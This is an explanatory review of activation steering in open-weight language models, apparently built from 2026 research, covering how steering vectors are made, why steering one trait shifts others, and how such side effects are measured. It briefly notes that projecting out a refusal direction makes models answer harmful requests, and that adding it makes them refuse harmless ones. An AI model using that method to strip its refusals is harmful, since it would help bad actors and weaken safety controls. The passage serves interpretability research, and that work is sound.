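# Goodhart-style side effects of steering a language model on one trait

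## What does it mean to steer one trait and hold the others fixed?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. The researcher leaves the trained parameters unchanged and shifts the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce its next word, in a direction associated with a trait such as conciseness, honesty or agreeableness. The method takes little compute, and switching it off restores the original model. It requires access to the model's internals, so most published work is on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

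Ideally, steering changes one trait and nothing else, but in practice other things often change too. The steered trait is the one the researcher means to change, and a measured trait is any other trait the researcher scores to see whether it moved. A side effect is an unintended change in a measured trait or in one of the model's abilities. Entanglement is the tendency of a push on one trait to change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models on about fifty behaviours, one at a time, and found side effects common in all three. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B (the number before the B is the parameter count in billions).

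### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, and in models of this size the list is a few thousand numbers long. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer works from the running total, anything a researcher adds to it partway through the stack can affect every later layer and the final probabilities.

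A list of numbers, such as a model's activation, is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, where directions and angles are defined. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a trait corresponds to a direction and that moving an activation along that direction strengthens the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea back to Word2vec, an early program for turning words into vectors. In Word2vec, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near the vector for "queen".

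### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe is a difference of means. As Lambert describes it, a strong language model first writes pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and one suppressing it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of instruction. The researcher records the activations at one layer, averages them over the tokens of each answer and then over all the answers in each set, and subtracts:

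v = (average activation of answers that show the trait) − (average activation of answers that do not)

Features that the two sets share, such as the language and most of the subject matter, roughly cancel, so v contains mainly the differences between the sets, including ones the researcher never had in mind.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied this recipe to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It failed in one case because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, which left nothing to average. Ong and colleagues instead take about fifty pairs of prompts per behaviour and record the activation at the last token of each prompt. Both procedures are called "difference of means", but the first averages activations from while the model is answering and the second averages activations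 from just before it answers, so they may not yield the same vector.

The method dates from 2023. That year, Turner and colleagues steered with the difference between a single pair of prompts, Zou and colleagues used the main axis of variation among many paired differences, and Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of attention heads (components inside a layer) instead of the residual stream. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs, and Ong and colleagues follow that version.

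### Adding the vector, or projecting it out

With v in hand, the researcher changes the activation at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the model's activation without steering, v is the steering vector, a is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation the model carries forward. A positive a amplifies the trait, a negative a suppresses it, and at zero the model runs as usual. Zeng and colleagues raised a from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Lambert illustrates such a scale with a vector for "evil": at 0.5 the model gives slightly less ethical advice but remains mostly helpful, while at 2.5 it produces extreme and harmful content.

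Strengths from different papers are not comparable, and even on the same scale, a strength that is small for one model can be far too large for another. Ong and colleagues scale v to length one and multiply it by the average length of an activation at that layer, so a strength of 0.06 adds a vector 6% as long as a typical activation. The highest strength at which the model still wrote coherent text was between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

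A researcher can also remove a direction v from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. This is called projection, or directional ablation. If v has length one, the result is h′ = h − (h·v)v, where h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between adding a direction and projecting it out. If h is (5, 5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the reading h·v is 7. Adding v with a strength of 2 gives (6.2, 6.6) and raises the reading to 9. Projecting v out gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the reading to 0. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while projection removes however much of the direction each activation already had, with no strength to set.

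*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of intervention on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of its five methods add a vector. The fourth projects the direction out at the input of every layer and again at the outputs of each layer's components, a much more pervasive change than adding a vector at a single layer. The fifth removes the direction and then restores its average level in examples without the trait. The choice matters for refusal, because projecting out the refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests, while adding it, according to earlier work the paper cites, makes models refuse all requests, including harmless ones.

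### Reading a trait and pushing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that estimates a property from activations without changing the model. A steering vector changes the activations and provides no estimate. Either can serve as a control signal, the general term for an internal direction or feature that people use to measure a property, steer it, or train on it.

The same vector can both steer a trait and predict it. Lambert describes how the projection of the activation at the last prompt token onto a trait's vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer. But success at steering does not guarantee success at prediction, or the reverse. Ong and colleagues tried to steer 67 behaviours and counted a vector as valid only if it reliably moved the judged score of its own behaviour in the right direction. In the two Gemma models 52 vectors passed, and in Qwen2.5-7B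 47 did. They trained a probe for all 67 behaviours, since a probe only has to recognise a behaviour in ordinary text, and between 37 and 46 probes per model met the standard for reliable recognition.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for directions matching the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. The directions were useful for detecting traits, but how well they steered depended heavily on context, and an explicit personality cue in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vector.

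### Two meanings of "held fixed"

"The other traits stay fixed" can be a statement about activations or a statement about answers.

In the geometric sense, holding the other traits fixed means that the push does not move the activation along any of their directions. Anyone who has the trait vectors can check this with arithmetic, without generating any text. If v and w are the vectors for two traits, both of length one, a push of strength a along v changes the reading along w by a times the cosine of the angle between them. The change is zero if the vectors are perpendicular, but trait vectors are often far from perpendicular. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.68 between the vectors for extraversion and openness, so a push of one unit toward extraversion also moves the activation 0.68 units toward openness. For extraversion and conscientiousness, the cosine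 is only 0.04.

In the behavioural sense, holding the other traits fixed means that their scores in the model's answers do not change. This takes far more work to establish, because the researcher has to generate answers with and without steering and score both sets for every measured trait, using either a benchmark or a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. Siu and colleagues use this sense when they measure entanglement as the change in scores outside the steered trait, as do Ong and colleagues. The result also depends on which traits the researcher measures and which prompts they use. For example, a changed tendency to refuse would not show in answers to "Book me a flight", because a model has no reason to refuse that request. The behavioural sense is the one that matters in practice, because people who use a model see only its answers.

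Holding a trait fixed in the geometric sense does not guarantee that it stays fixed in behaviour, because the activation still has to pass through the rest of the model. Suppose v is (1, 0) and w is (0, 1), so they are perpendicular at the layer where the researcher adds the push. If the next few layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), the push now points partly along w, and the second trait may change. Ong and colleagues allow for this by reading behaviours four or five layers above the push. A trait may also affect the answers through directions other than the one extracted for it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) makes steering vectors perpendicular before applying them together, but acknowledges that some interference remains.

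An activation can also move a good deal while the model's answers stay much the same, so a change in activation is not enough to infer a change in behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared steering with a vector v against steering with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, on a Llama and a Qwen model, for formality, politeness and sentiment. Over ten random vectors, the average difference in effect was between 0.06 and 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the trait and model, which is below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. This does not show that steering has no side effects, because the test used random directions rather than the directions of other traits, and compared only how well the vectors steered.

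### Side effects and changes the trait entails

Some changes are part of the steered trait by definition. A more concise answer is shorter, so a lower word count is not a side effect of steering toward conciseness. Sounding less expert would be a side effect, because a short answer can still sound expert.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, measured how asking for one trait affects another, using prompts rather than steering vectors. They asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to be concise, and a judge model compared each answer with one the same model gave without the request. The concise answer won on expertise in 25.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Asking the models to be efficient also made most answers shorter, but those answers won on expertise in 37.8% of comparisons. The apparent loss of expertise therefore probably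 does not depend on brevity alone. This comparison is loose, because the win rate for length counts how often answers were shorter, not by how much.

Cho and colleagues define a side effect as an unintended and unexpected shift in a style other than the requested one, and they admit that "unintended" is subjective. Two results from Ong and colleagues on Gemma-3-4B illustrate the difficulty. Steering toward minimal answers, which are limited to what the user asked, lowered initiative by 0.90 points on a four-point scale. They define initiative as going beyond the literal request, so this drop follows almost directly from the definitions. Steering toward clear explanations of policy when declining a request raised initiative by 1.09 points, although the definitions of those two traits don't require it.

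If most side effects resembled the first case, entanglement would mostly reflect how the behaviours are defined. Ong and colleagues tested this by searching text from the unsteered models for pairs of mutually exclusive behaviours, where a high score on one went with a low score on the other at least 95% of the time in both directions. Such pairs made up 13.3% of all pairs in Gemma-3-4B and 12.8% of the significant side effects, and the two shares were just as close in the other two models. Mutually exclusive behaviours were therefore no more prone to side effects than the rest. The test would miss behaviours that overlap in meaning, which are often harder to judge. In the data behind *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, examples meant to show only warmth or only sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) sometimes showed both, and hardly any were warm without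 being sycophantic. It is therefore unclear whether extra flattery is a side effect of steering toward warmth or part of what "warmth" meant in that data.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Lambert also gives the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers at least four mechanisms, all of which involve a proxy, which is the quantity someone can push, and a goal, which is what that person wants. In Lambert's example of training on human preferences, the proxy is the score from a model of those preferences and the goal is a satisfied user. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. In steering, the proxy is movement along the vector, and the goal is to change one trait while keeping the rest fixed. If v has length one, a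 push of strength a raises the reading along v by exactly a at that layer, whatever happens to the answers. Computing v as a difference of means also doesn't take into account the goal of keeping the other traits fixed.

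## Why does one direction carry more than one trait?

The simplest explanation of side effects is that the two sets of examples used to compute a difference of means rarely differ only in the trait. Researchers have also pointed to the crowding of features inside the model, to regions of activation space that several behaviours share, and to the many different vectors that can steer a trait equally well. These explanations are compatible, but the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

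### Confounded examples

A confound is a property that differs between the two sets of examples along with the trait. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for politeness, and the polite answers are longer than the impolite ones. On average, the two sets differ by 2 units in the direction for politeness and by 1.5 units in a perpendicular direction that tracks answer length. The difference of means is (2, 1.5), and dividing it by its size, √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). Adding 5 times this unit vector to an activation moves it 4 units in the politeness direction and 3 units in the answer-length direction.

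Matching the two sets of examples more closely in answer length reduces the side effect. If the gap in answer length shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, the unit vector becomes about (0.97, 0.24), and a push of 5 moves the activation 4.85 units in politeness and only 1.2 in answer length. A weaker push along the original vector doesn't help, because it changes both traits in the same ratio as a stronger one. A push of 1 moves the activation 0.8 units in politeness and 0.6 in answer length. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help either, since the polite ones would still be longer.

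In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its data from a single topic. Their steering vector was the average activation for a concept minus the average over all concepts, which is closely related to the difference of means. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction.

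The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. This score combines how strongly the concept appears, how fluent the answer is and how well it follows the instruction. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, which is good evidence that the confound had caused the drop. But they measured only the loss on the steered concept, not whether the answers drifted toward the planted topic, which is the side effect the arithmetic predicts. The paper's experiments cover Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

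A steering vector can consist almost entirely of a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The vector is built by contrasting the model's successes and failures on the contradiction items. On those items, the correct answer is "contradiction", and the model's wrong answer is nearly always "entailment". The difference between success and failure is therefore almost the same as the difference between the two labels, so a vector meant to improve reasoning may mostly push the model toward answering "contradiction". One such vector lowered accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

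*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also finds that the steering effect depends on the form of the answer. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding of the answers and about zero with the encoding reversed. It was 5.49 and 4.71 with two other encodings, so the form of the answer probably explains only part of the effect.

Using the main axis of variation instead of a difference of means does not solve the problem, because that axis follows whatever varies most, which may be the topic. Siu and colleagues suggest that methods using this axis might suit diffuse behaviours such as hallucination, though they would also pick up more variation unrelated to the task. They offer this as a conjecture and say they cannot distinguish it from the alternatives with their data.

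*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests where a vector's effect comes from by repeating the extraction procedure on the same examples with shuffled labels. The resulting vectors had almost no effect, while the real ones produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). The effect therefore comes from what consistently differs between the sets of examples with different labels. The test does not show that this difference is the trait, because shuffling the labels would also remove the effect of any confound.

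Random differences between examples can also affect the steering vector. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) cites earlier work in which noise in the examples put irrelevant features into difference-of-means vectors. If an irrelevant property varies randomly from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1 unit, its average over 50 pairs will typically be off by about 0.14 units (1/√50). Using four times as many pairs would halve that error but would not shrink a confound.

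Confounding has the firmest support of the proposed causes. Its effect follows arithmetically from how researchers compute the vector, and the planted topic shows that the contamination can be severe. It is much less clear how much of the entanglement in published vectors comes from confounds. Researchers may also be unable to remove some confounds by balancing the data. In the warmth and sycophancy data described earlier, hardly any warm examples were free of sycophancy, so a researcher would have had almost nothing to balance with.

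### Superposition

Even with balanced examples, a steering vector may still carry more than one trait if the model stores traits in overlapping directions. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so that some of their directions must overlap.

The smallest case is three features in a plane. Spaced evenly, they point 120 degrees apart, for example along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The cosine between any two is −0.5, so a push of 2 along one lowers the reading along each of the others by 1. Better examples can't fix this, because no push within the plane changes one reading and leaves the other two unchanged.

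Real models have far more dimensions. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4096), positive or negative. A push of 5 along one would move the reading along the other by only 0.08. The cosine of 0.68 between the extraversion and openness vectors, mentioned earlier, is about forty times larger, so random crowding alone cannot explain the strongest overlaps. Superposition could still contribute if models store related features closer together than chance would place them, or if many small overlaps add up.

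Siu and colleagues suggest, explicitly as a hypothesis, that superposition causes the entanglement they measured in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. This would explain why the side effects depended on the combination of model, method and steered behaviour, because each model could pack its features differently and each extraction method could pick up a different mixture of them.

To show that superposition causes a side effect, a researcher would have to isolate the overlapping features behind it and show that the steering vector contains them. Siu and colleagues did not attempt this. They note that the theory they draw on, from Elhage and colleagues in 2022, was based on toy models, and that nobody has yet validated it at the scale of a language model. They also mention a simpler reading of their results, that the methods capture different amounts of irrelevant variation from the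 examples. This reading is close to the confound explanation and doesn't require superposition.

### Shared subspaces

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much behaviours overlap inside each of six models and how editing one behaviour affects the others. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The paper represented each behaviour as a two-dimensional subspace (a plane through activation space) rather than a single direction, because examples of the same behaviour varied along more than one axis.

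The five "behaviours" in the main experiment are refusals of requests that are harmful, infringe copyright, are sexually explicit, are deceptive, or break a platform's policy. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote 100 requests for each category. Sharma and colleagues compared activations under matched prompts that favoured refusing or complying, and kept the two main axes along which those comparisons varied. They measured the outcome as a margin, the log-probability of the label "refuse" minus that of "comply". Raising the margin by 1 multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.7.

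Two planes in a high-dimensional space meet at two principal angles. The smaller is the least angle between any line in one plane and any line in the other. The larger is the angle between two other lines, each lying in one of the planes and perpendicular to the first line in that plane. Overlap is the average of the squared cosines of the two angles, and it ranges from 0 for fully perpendicular planes to 1 for identical ones. For angles of 30 and 80 degrees, the squared cosines are 0.75 and 0.03, so the overlap is 0.39.

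All five categories end in the same choice between refusing and complying, which could make their planes overlap even if they had nothing else in common. Sharma and colleagues therefore removed the two axes most correlated with the margin, which they called the decision subspace, before measuring overlap. Over the last twelve layers, the average overlap between categories was still 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random planes.

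To measure side effects, they projected one category's plane out of the activation and recorded the change in margin for all five categories on held-out requests. The table gives the average absolute change over the last twelve layers.

| Model | Edited category | Other categories, average | Most affected other category | Any category, random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
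| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

When Sharma and colleagues edited one category, the most affected other category changed more, on average, than the one they had edited. Removing a random plane did almost nothing, so projection itself cannot be the cause. A gentler intervention was no more selective. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, removing the whole plane changed the target category by 3.26 and the most affected other category by 3.33. Removing a tenth of the activation's component in the plane changed the target by 0.09 and the most affected other category by 0.20.

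The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for policy violations changed the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the plane for harmful requests changed the margin for policy violations by only 0.21. Overlap between the two planes cannot explain this difference, because overlap is symmetric.

Overlap also predicted the size of the effects only weakly. The correlation between the two was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap accounted for roughly 18%, 5% and 3% of the variation in effect size. In the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

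To explain the rest, Sharma and colleagues propose decision coupling, which is how close a behaviour's plane lies to the decision subspace. They suggest that removing a closely coupled plane disturbs the decision itself and every behaviour that depends on it. In their account, large side effects occur mainly when two behaviours overlap and the edited one is closely coupled. Their plots for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, which combine many layers and pairs of categories, fit this fairly well.

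Sharma and colleagues' results for individual categories fit the decision-coupling explanation less well. If decision coupling set the size of the effects, removing a category with a smaller angle to the decision subspace would change the other categories more. The next table shows each category's smaller principal angle to that subspace and the average change in the other four categories when it was removed, calculated from the effects they report at one layer.

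| Category removed | Gemma-2-9B, angle | Gemma-2-9B, change in others | Mistral-7B, angle | Mistral-7B, change in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37° | 3.2 | 72° | 1.5 |
| Against policy | 49° | 7.8 | 65° | 15.2 |
| Harmful | 57° | 0.3 | 73° | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | 75° | 7.4 | 35° | 0.5 |
| Sexually explicit | 80° | 0.8 | 56° | 16.8 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the deceptive category is far from the decision subspace, yet removing it had nearly the largest effect on the other categories. In Mistral-7B, it is the closest category, and removing it had very little effect. The appendix on larger models reports the opposite relation in several models, with larger angles going with larger effects. Decision coupling may partly explain why side effects are asymmetric, but this evidence is too mixed to rely on.

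It is also uncertain how distinct the planes are. Sharma and colleagues tested each plane's stability by re-estimating it from resampled examples. On average, a category's plane overlapped with its own re-estimates by 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. At the same layer, the planes of different categories overlapped by an average of 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31. The planes are far from random, but in Mistral-7B especially, two estimates of one category's plane were hardly more alike than the planes of two different categories.

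Another test bears on whether shared directions cause the side effects. Sharma and colleagues split overlapping planes into a shared part and a private part. If shared directions fully explained the side effects, removing a private part should not affect the other categories. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the private part of the deceptive category's plane changed the target category by 1.14 and another category by as much as 1.19. These effects are about a third as large as those from removing the full plane, but no more selective.

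The study is weaker evidence about steering in general than its title might suggest. Every behaviour in the main experiment is a kind of refusal, scored by the same choice between two labels. Sharma and colleagues projected out the planes they had found before removing the decision subspace, so an edit could remove part of the decision that all five categories share. Large effects on neighbouring categories are therefore not very surprising. They found similar patterns with eight categories of refusal from existing datasets, and with sycophancy about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. But they never edited refusal and measured sycophancy, or the reverse, so it is still unknown whether shared subspaces connect traits as different as conciseness and expertise.

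The intervention also projects out a whole plane, whereas ordinary steering adds a single vector. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one direction per category changed the edited category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2 on average. Removing two changed them by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three by 4.2 and 5.1. Removing one direction was the most selective but also had the weakest effect, so the main results may overstate how much an ordinary steering vector affects other categories.

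### Many vectors with the same effect

A trait may not have one particular steering vector. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that, under certain assumptions, infinitely many vectors with different directions produce the same output, so behaviour alone cannot identify a steering vector.

The proof concerns the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. A small push of strength a along v changes the logits by approximately a·Jv, where J is a matrix recording how sensitive each logit is to each entry of the activation. Suppose a direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, and the model's output is the same with v + v₀ as with v. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. For example, if an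 activation had three entries and the later layers used only the first two, then (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 7) would all steer identically.

Venkatesh and Kurapath state three mild assumptions: the model's computations are smooth enough for a linear approximation, the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and at least some pushes affect the output. Their proof also needs a direction v₀ that has no effect on the output for any prompt. But J changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that does nothing for one prompt may affect the output for another. The proof does not account for this and treats the ineffective directions as the same for all prompts.

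Directions with no effect may not exist, either. A language model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand entries in an activation, so every direction could in principle have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have almost none. They counted the dimensions along which activations vary appreciably and found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

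This is weak support. Pushing activations along a direction may change the output even if they rarely vary along it on their own, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly check the link between variation and effect. The count also comes from only 200 prompts, so if each prompt supplied one activation, the data could span at most 200 dimensions.

They tested the claim on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they compared a difference-of-means vector with one taken from the main axis of variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so the vectors pointed in quite different directions, but their effects on the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This small difference is informative only if both vectors change the trait substantially, since two vectors with no effect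 would also match.

The earlier finding that a random perpendicular vector barely changes the trait classifiers' scores needs a similar qualification, because adding the vector still changes the output substantially. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how far the added vector moved the logits. Depending on the trait, this distance was 85% to 105% of the distance that steering moved them in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54% to 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

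The implications of non-identifiability for side effects depend on how strictly two vectors match. If their outputs are identical, so are their side effects, and non-identifiability causes no entanglement of its own. It does make the angle between two trait vectors harder to interpret. In the three-entry example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) steer the model identically. But if another trait's vector is (0, 0.6, 0.8), it is perpendicular to (1, 0, 0) and has a cosine of 0.57 with (1, 0, 1).

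The logit measurements suggest that in real models, many vectors have about the same effect on the steered trait but different effects on the rest of the output. If so, a good score on the steered trait does not guarantee that a vector affects only that trait, and some high-scoring vectors may have fewer side effects than others. Siu and colleagues saw such a difference in Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods made the model much less likely to state unsupported facts, but one also made it less likely to contradict the text it was given, while the other made it more likely to do so.

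## How are side effects detected, and how common are they?

Researchers can detect a side effect only if they score the trait that changed, so they have to measure many traits. They also need prompts on which each trait could appear and a way to separate real changes from noise. Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on one behaviour at a time and scored the answers on all 67 behaviours in their list. The result is a cross-effect matrix, a table in which each entry gives the effect of steering the row's behaviour on the column's behaviour.

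### Building the cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include using analogies, showing empathy, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. The prompts come in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding tasks, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests that border on harmful. Each set gives the model a chance to show certain behaviours without naming them. For instance, the model can show empathy to a user who is angry that an app has crashed for the third time, though the user doesn't ask for it.

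The first step is to check that each vector changes the behaviour it is meant to steer. A vector passed if it significantly moved the judged score of that behaviour in the intended direction on at least one prompt set, and never significantly in the wrong direction on any. In each Gemma model 52 vectors passed, and in Qwen2.5-7B 47 did. Without this check, the matrix would include the effects of vectors that do not steer the behaviour they are labelled with.

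Next, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed sound, meaning that every sampled answer passed two tests. Outside this range, garbled text would change the scores of many behaviours at once, which would look like dozens of side effects. The first test required the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered answer, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, to be at most 20% above normal. The second required a share of unique content of at least 0.3, to screen out repetitive answers.

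The resulting ranges cover both suppressing and amplifying the behaviour. The limits for Gemma-3-12B lie between ±0.02 and ±0.1, depending on the behaviour, and fall between those given earlier for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three vectors in Gemma-3-4B were applied at 2.5 times the limit found in a later check, so their side effects may be inflated. The three vectors together account for only 3.1% of the total effect in that model's matrix.

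Within each range, the researchers chose five evenly spaced strengths and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. This gave 20 answers per prompt, 1,920 per steered behaviour and about 128,000 per model.

The judge model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer on every behaviour, producing more than eight million scores per steered model. Each time, it received the user's request, the answer, a definition of one behaviour, and a scale from 1 to 4 with an example of each level. Three behaviours had a yes-or-no scale instead. Ong and colleagues calculated each score by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if the judge gives a 1 with probability 10%, a 2 with 20%, a 3 with 50% and a 4 with 20%, the score is 2.8. This average picks up small changes that would be hidden if they used only the most likely whole-number rating.

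To turn the scores into an effect, they fitted a straight line of score against strength for each prompt. For example, if the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.5, the best-fitting line rises by 0.12 points per 0.01 step. The range spans four steps, so the effect is 0.48 points. The matrix entry is based on the average slope over all 96 prompts.

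Each effect in the matrix is the change from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification. Amplifying a behaviour from the unsteered model should produce about half that change.

The last step is a significance test, which compares the average slope with how much the slopes vary from prompt to prompt. Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 pairs of a steered and a measured behaviour, so about 170 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false positives should make up no more than about 5% of the reported effects. They treated every pair that failed the test as having no effect.

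### How many side effects, and how large

Side effects turned out to be common in all three models.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered behaviours | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Average number per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
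| Size exceeded by the largest tenth | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Most of these effects are small. The scale spans three points, so a change of 0.20 over the full range of steering strengths is about a fifteenth of its length, and a reader comparing two answers might well miss it. But the largest effects would be hard to overlook. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward concrete solutions for a customer's problem raised the use of examples by 1.04 points, while steering toward minimal answers lowered it by 0.92. Steering toward security checks in code raised initiative by 0.92.

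The number of side effects also varies widely depending on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. If steering one behaviour changes another, steering the second does not necessarily have a matching effect on the first, which makes side effects harder to predict.

Gemma-3-4B has the fewest side effects in the table, but this does not establish that larger models have more. The calibrated ranges differ between models, and a model that can be steered relatively harder has more opportunity to show side effects, so Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model. A less sensitive test cannot explain the gap, because the smallest detectable change was about the same in all three models, between 0.10 and 0.12 points.

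*Persona Matters* (2026), by contrast, found smaller side effects in a larger model. It steered models toward various personas while they wrote short answers to exam questions, and a GPT-5.2 judge scored the quality of the answers. The normalised score changed by an average of 0.172 in Qwen3-4B and 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. The change was significant in 13 of 14 conditions in the smaller model and in none in the larger one. This comparison covers only answer quality in one pair of models. Sharma and colleagues found large side effects in models of up to 70B parameters, but only among kinds of refusal and kinds of sycophancy. None of these studies measured a wide range of behaviours in a model larger than 12B, so the figures of 33% to 50% should not be assumed to apply to much larger models.

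### Elaborate and terse answers

The side effects, which number over a thousand per model, may share causes. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. The elaborate end includes initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation from its prerequisites, while the terse end includes minimal answers and punchy advertising copy.

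In a pattern of this kind, each steering vector has a number for how far it pushes answers toward elaboration, and each measured behaviour has a number for how strongly its score rises with elaboration. The predicted side effect is the product of the two numbers. If a vector's number is 0.5 and a behaviour's number is 1.2, the behaviour's score should rise by 0.6 points. If the vector pushes toward terseness instead, with a number of −0.5, the score should fall by 0.6 points.

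This might only reflect how the researchers chose and defined the behaviours. If elaboration raises scores under many of the 67 definitions, those scores would rise and fall together in any text, steered or not. To check, Ong and colleagues analysed the scores of unsteered answers in the same way. The leading pattern in those scores accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance, and it had little in common with the leading pattern under steering.

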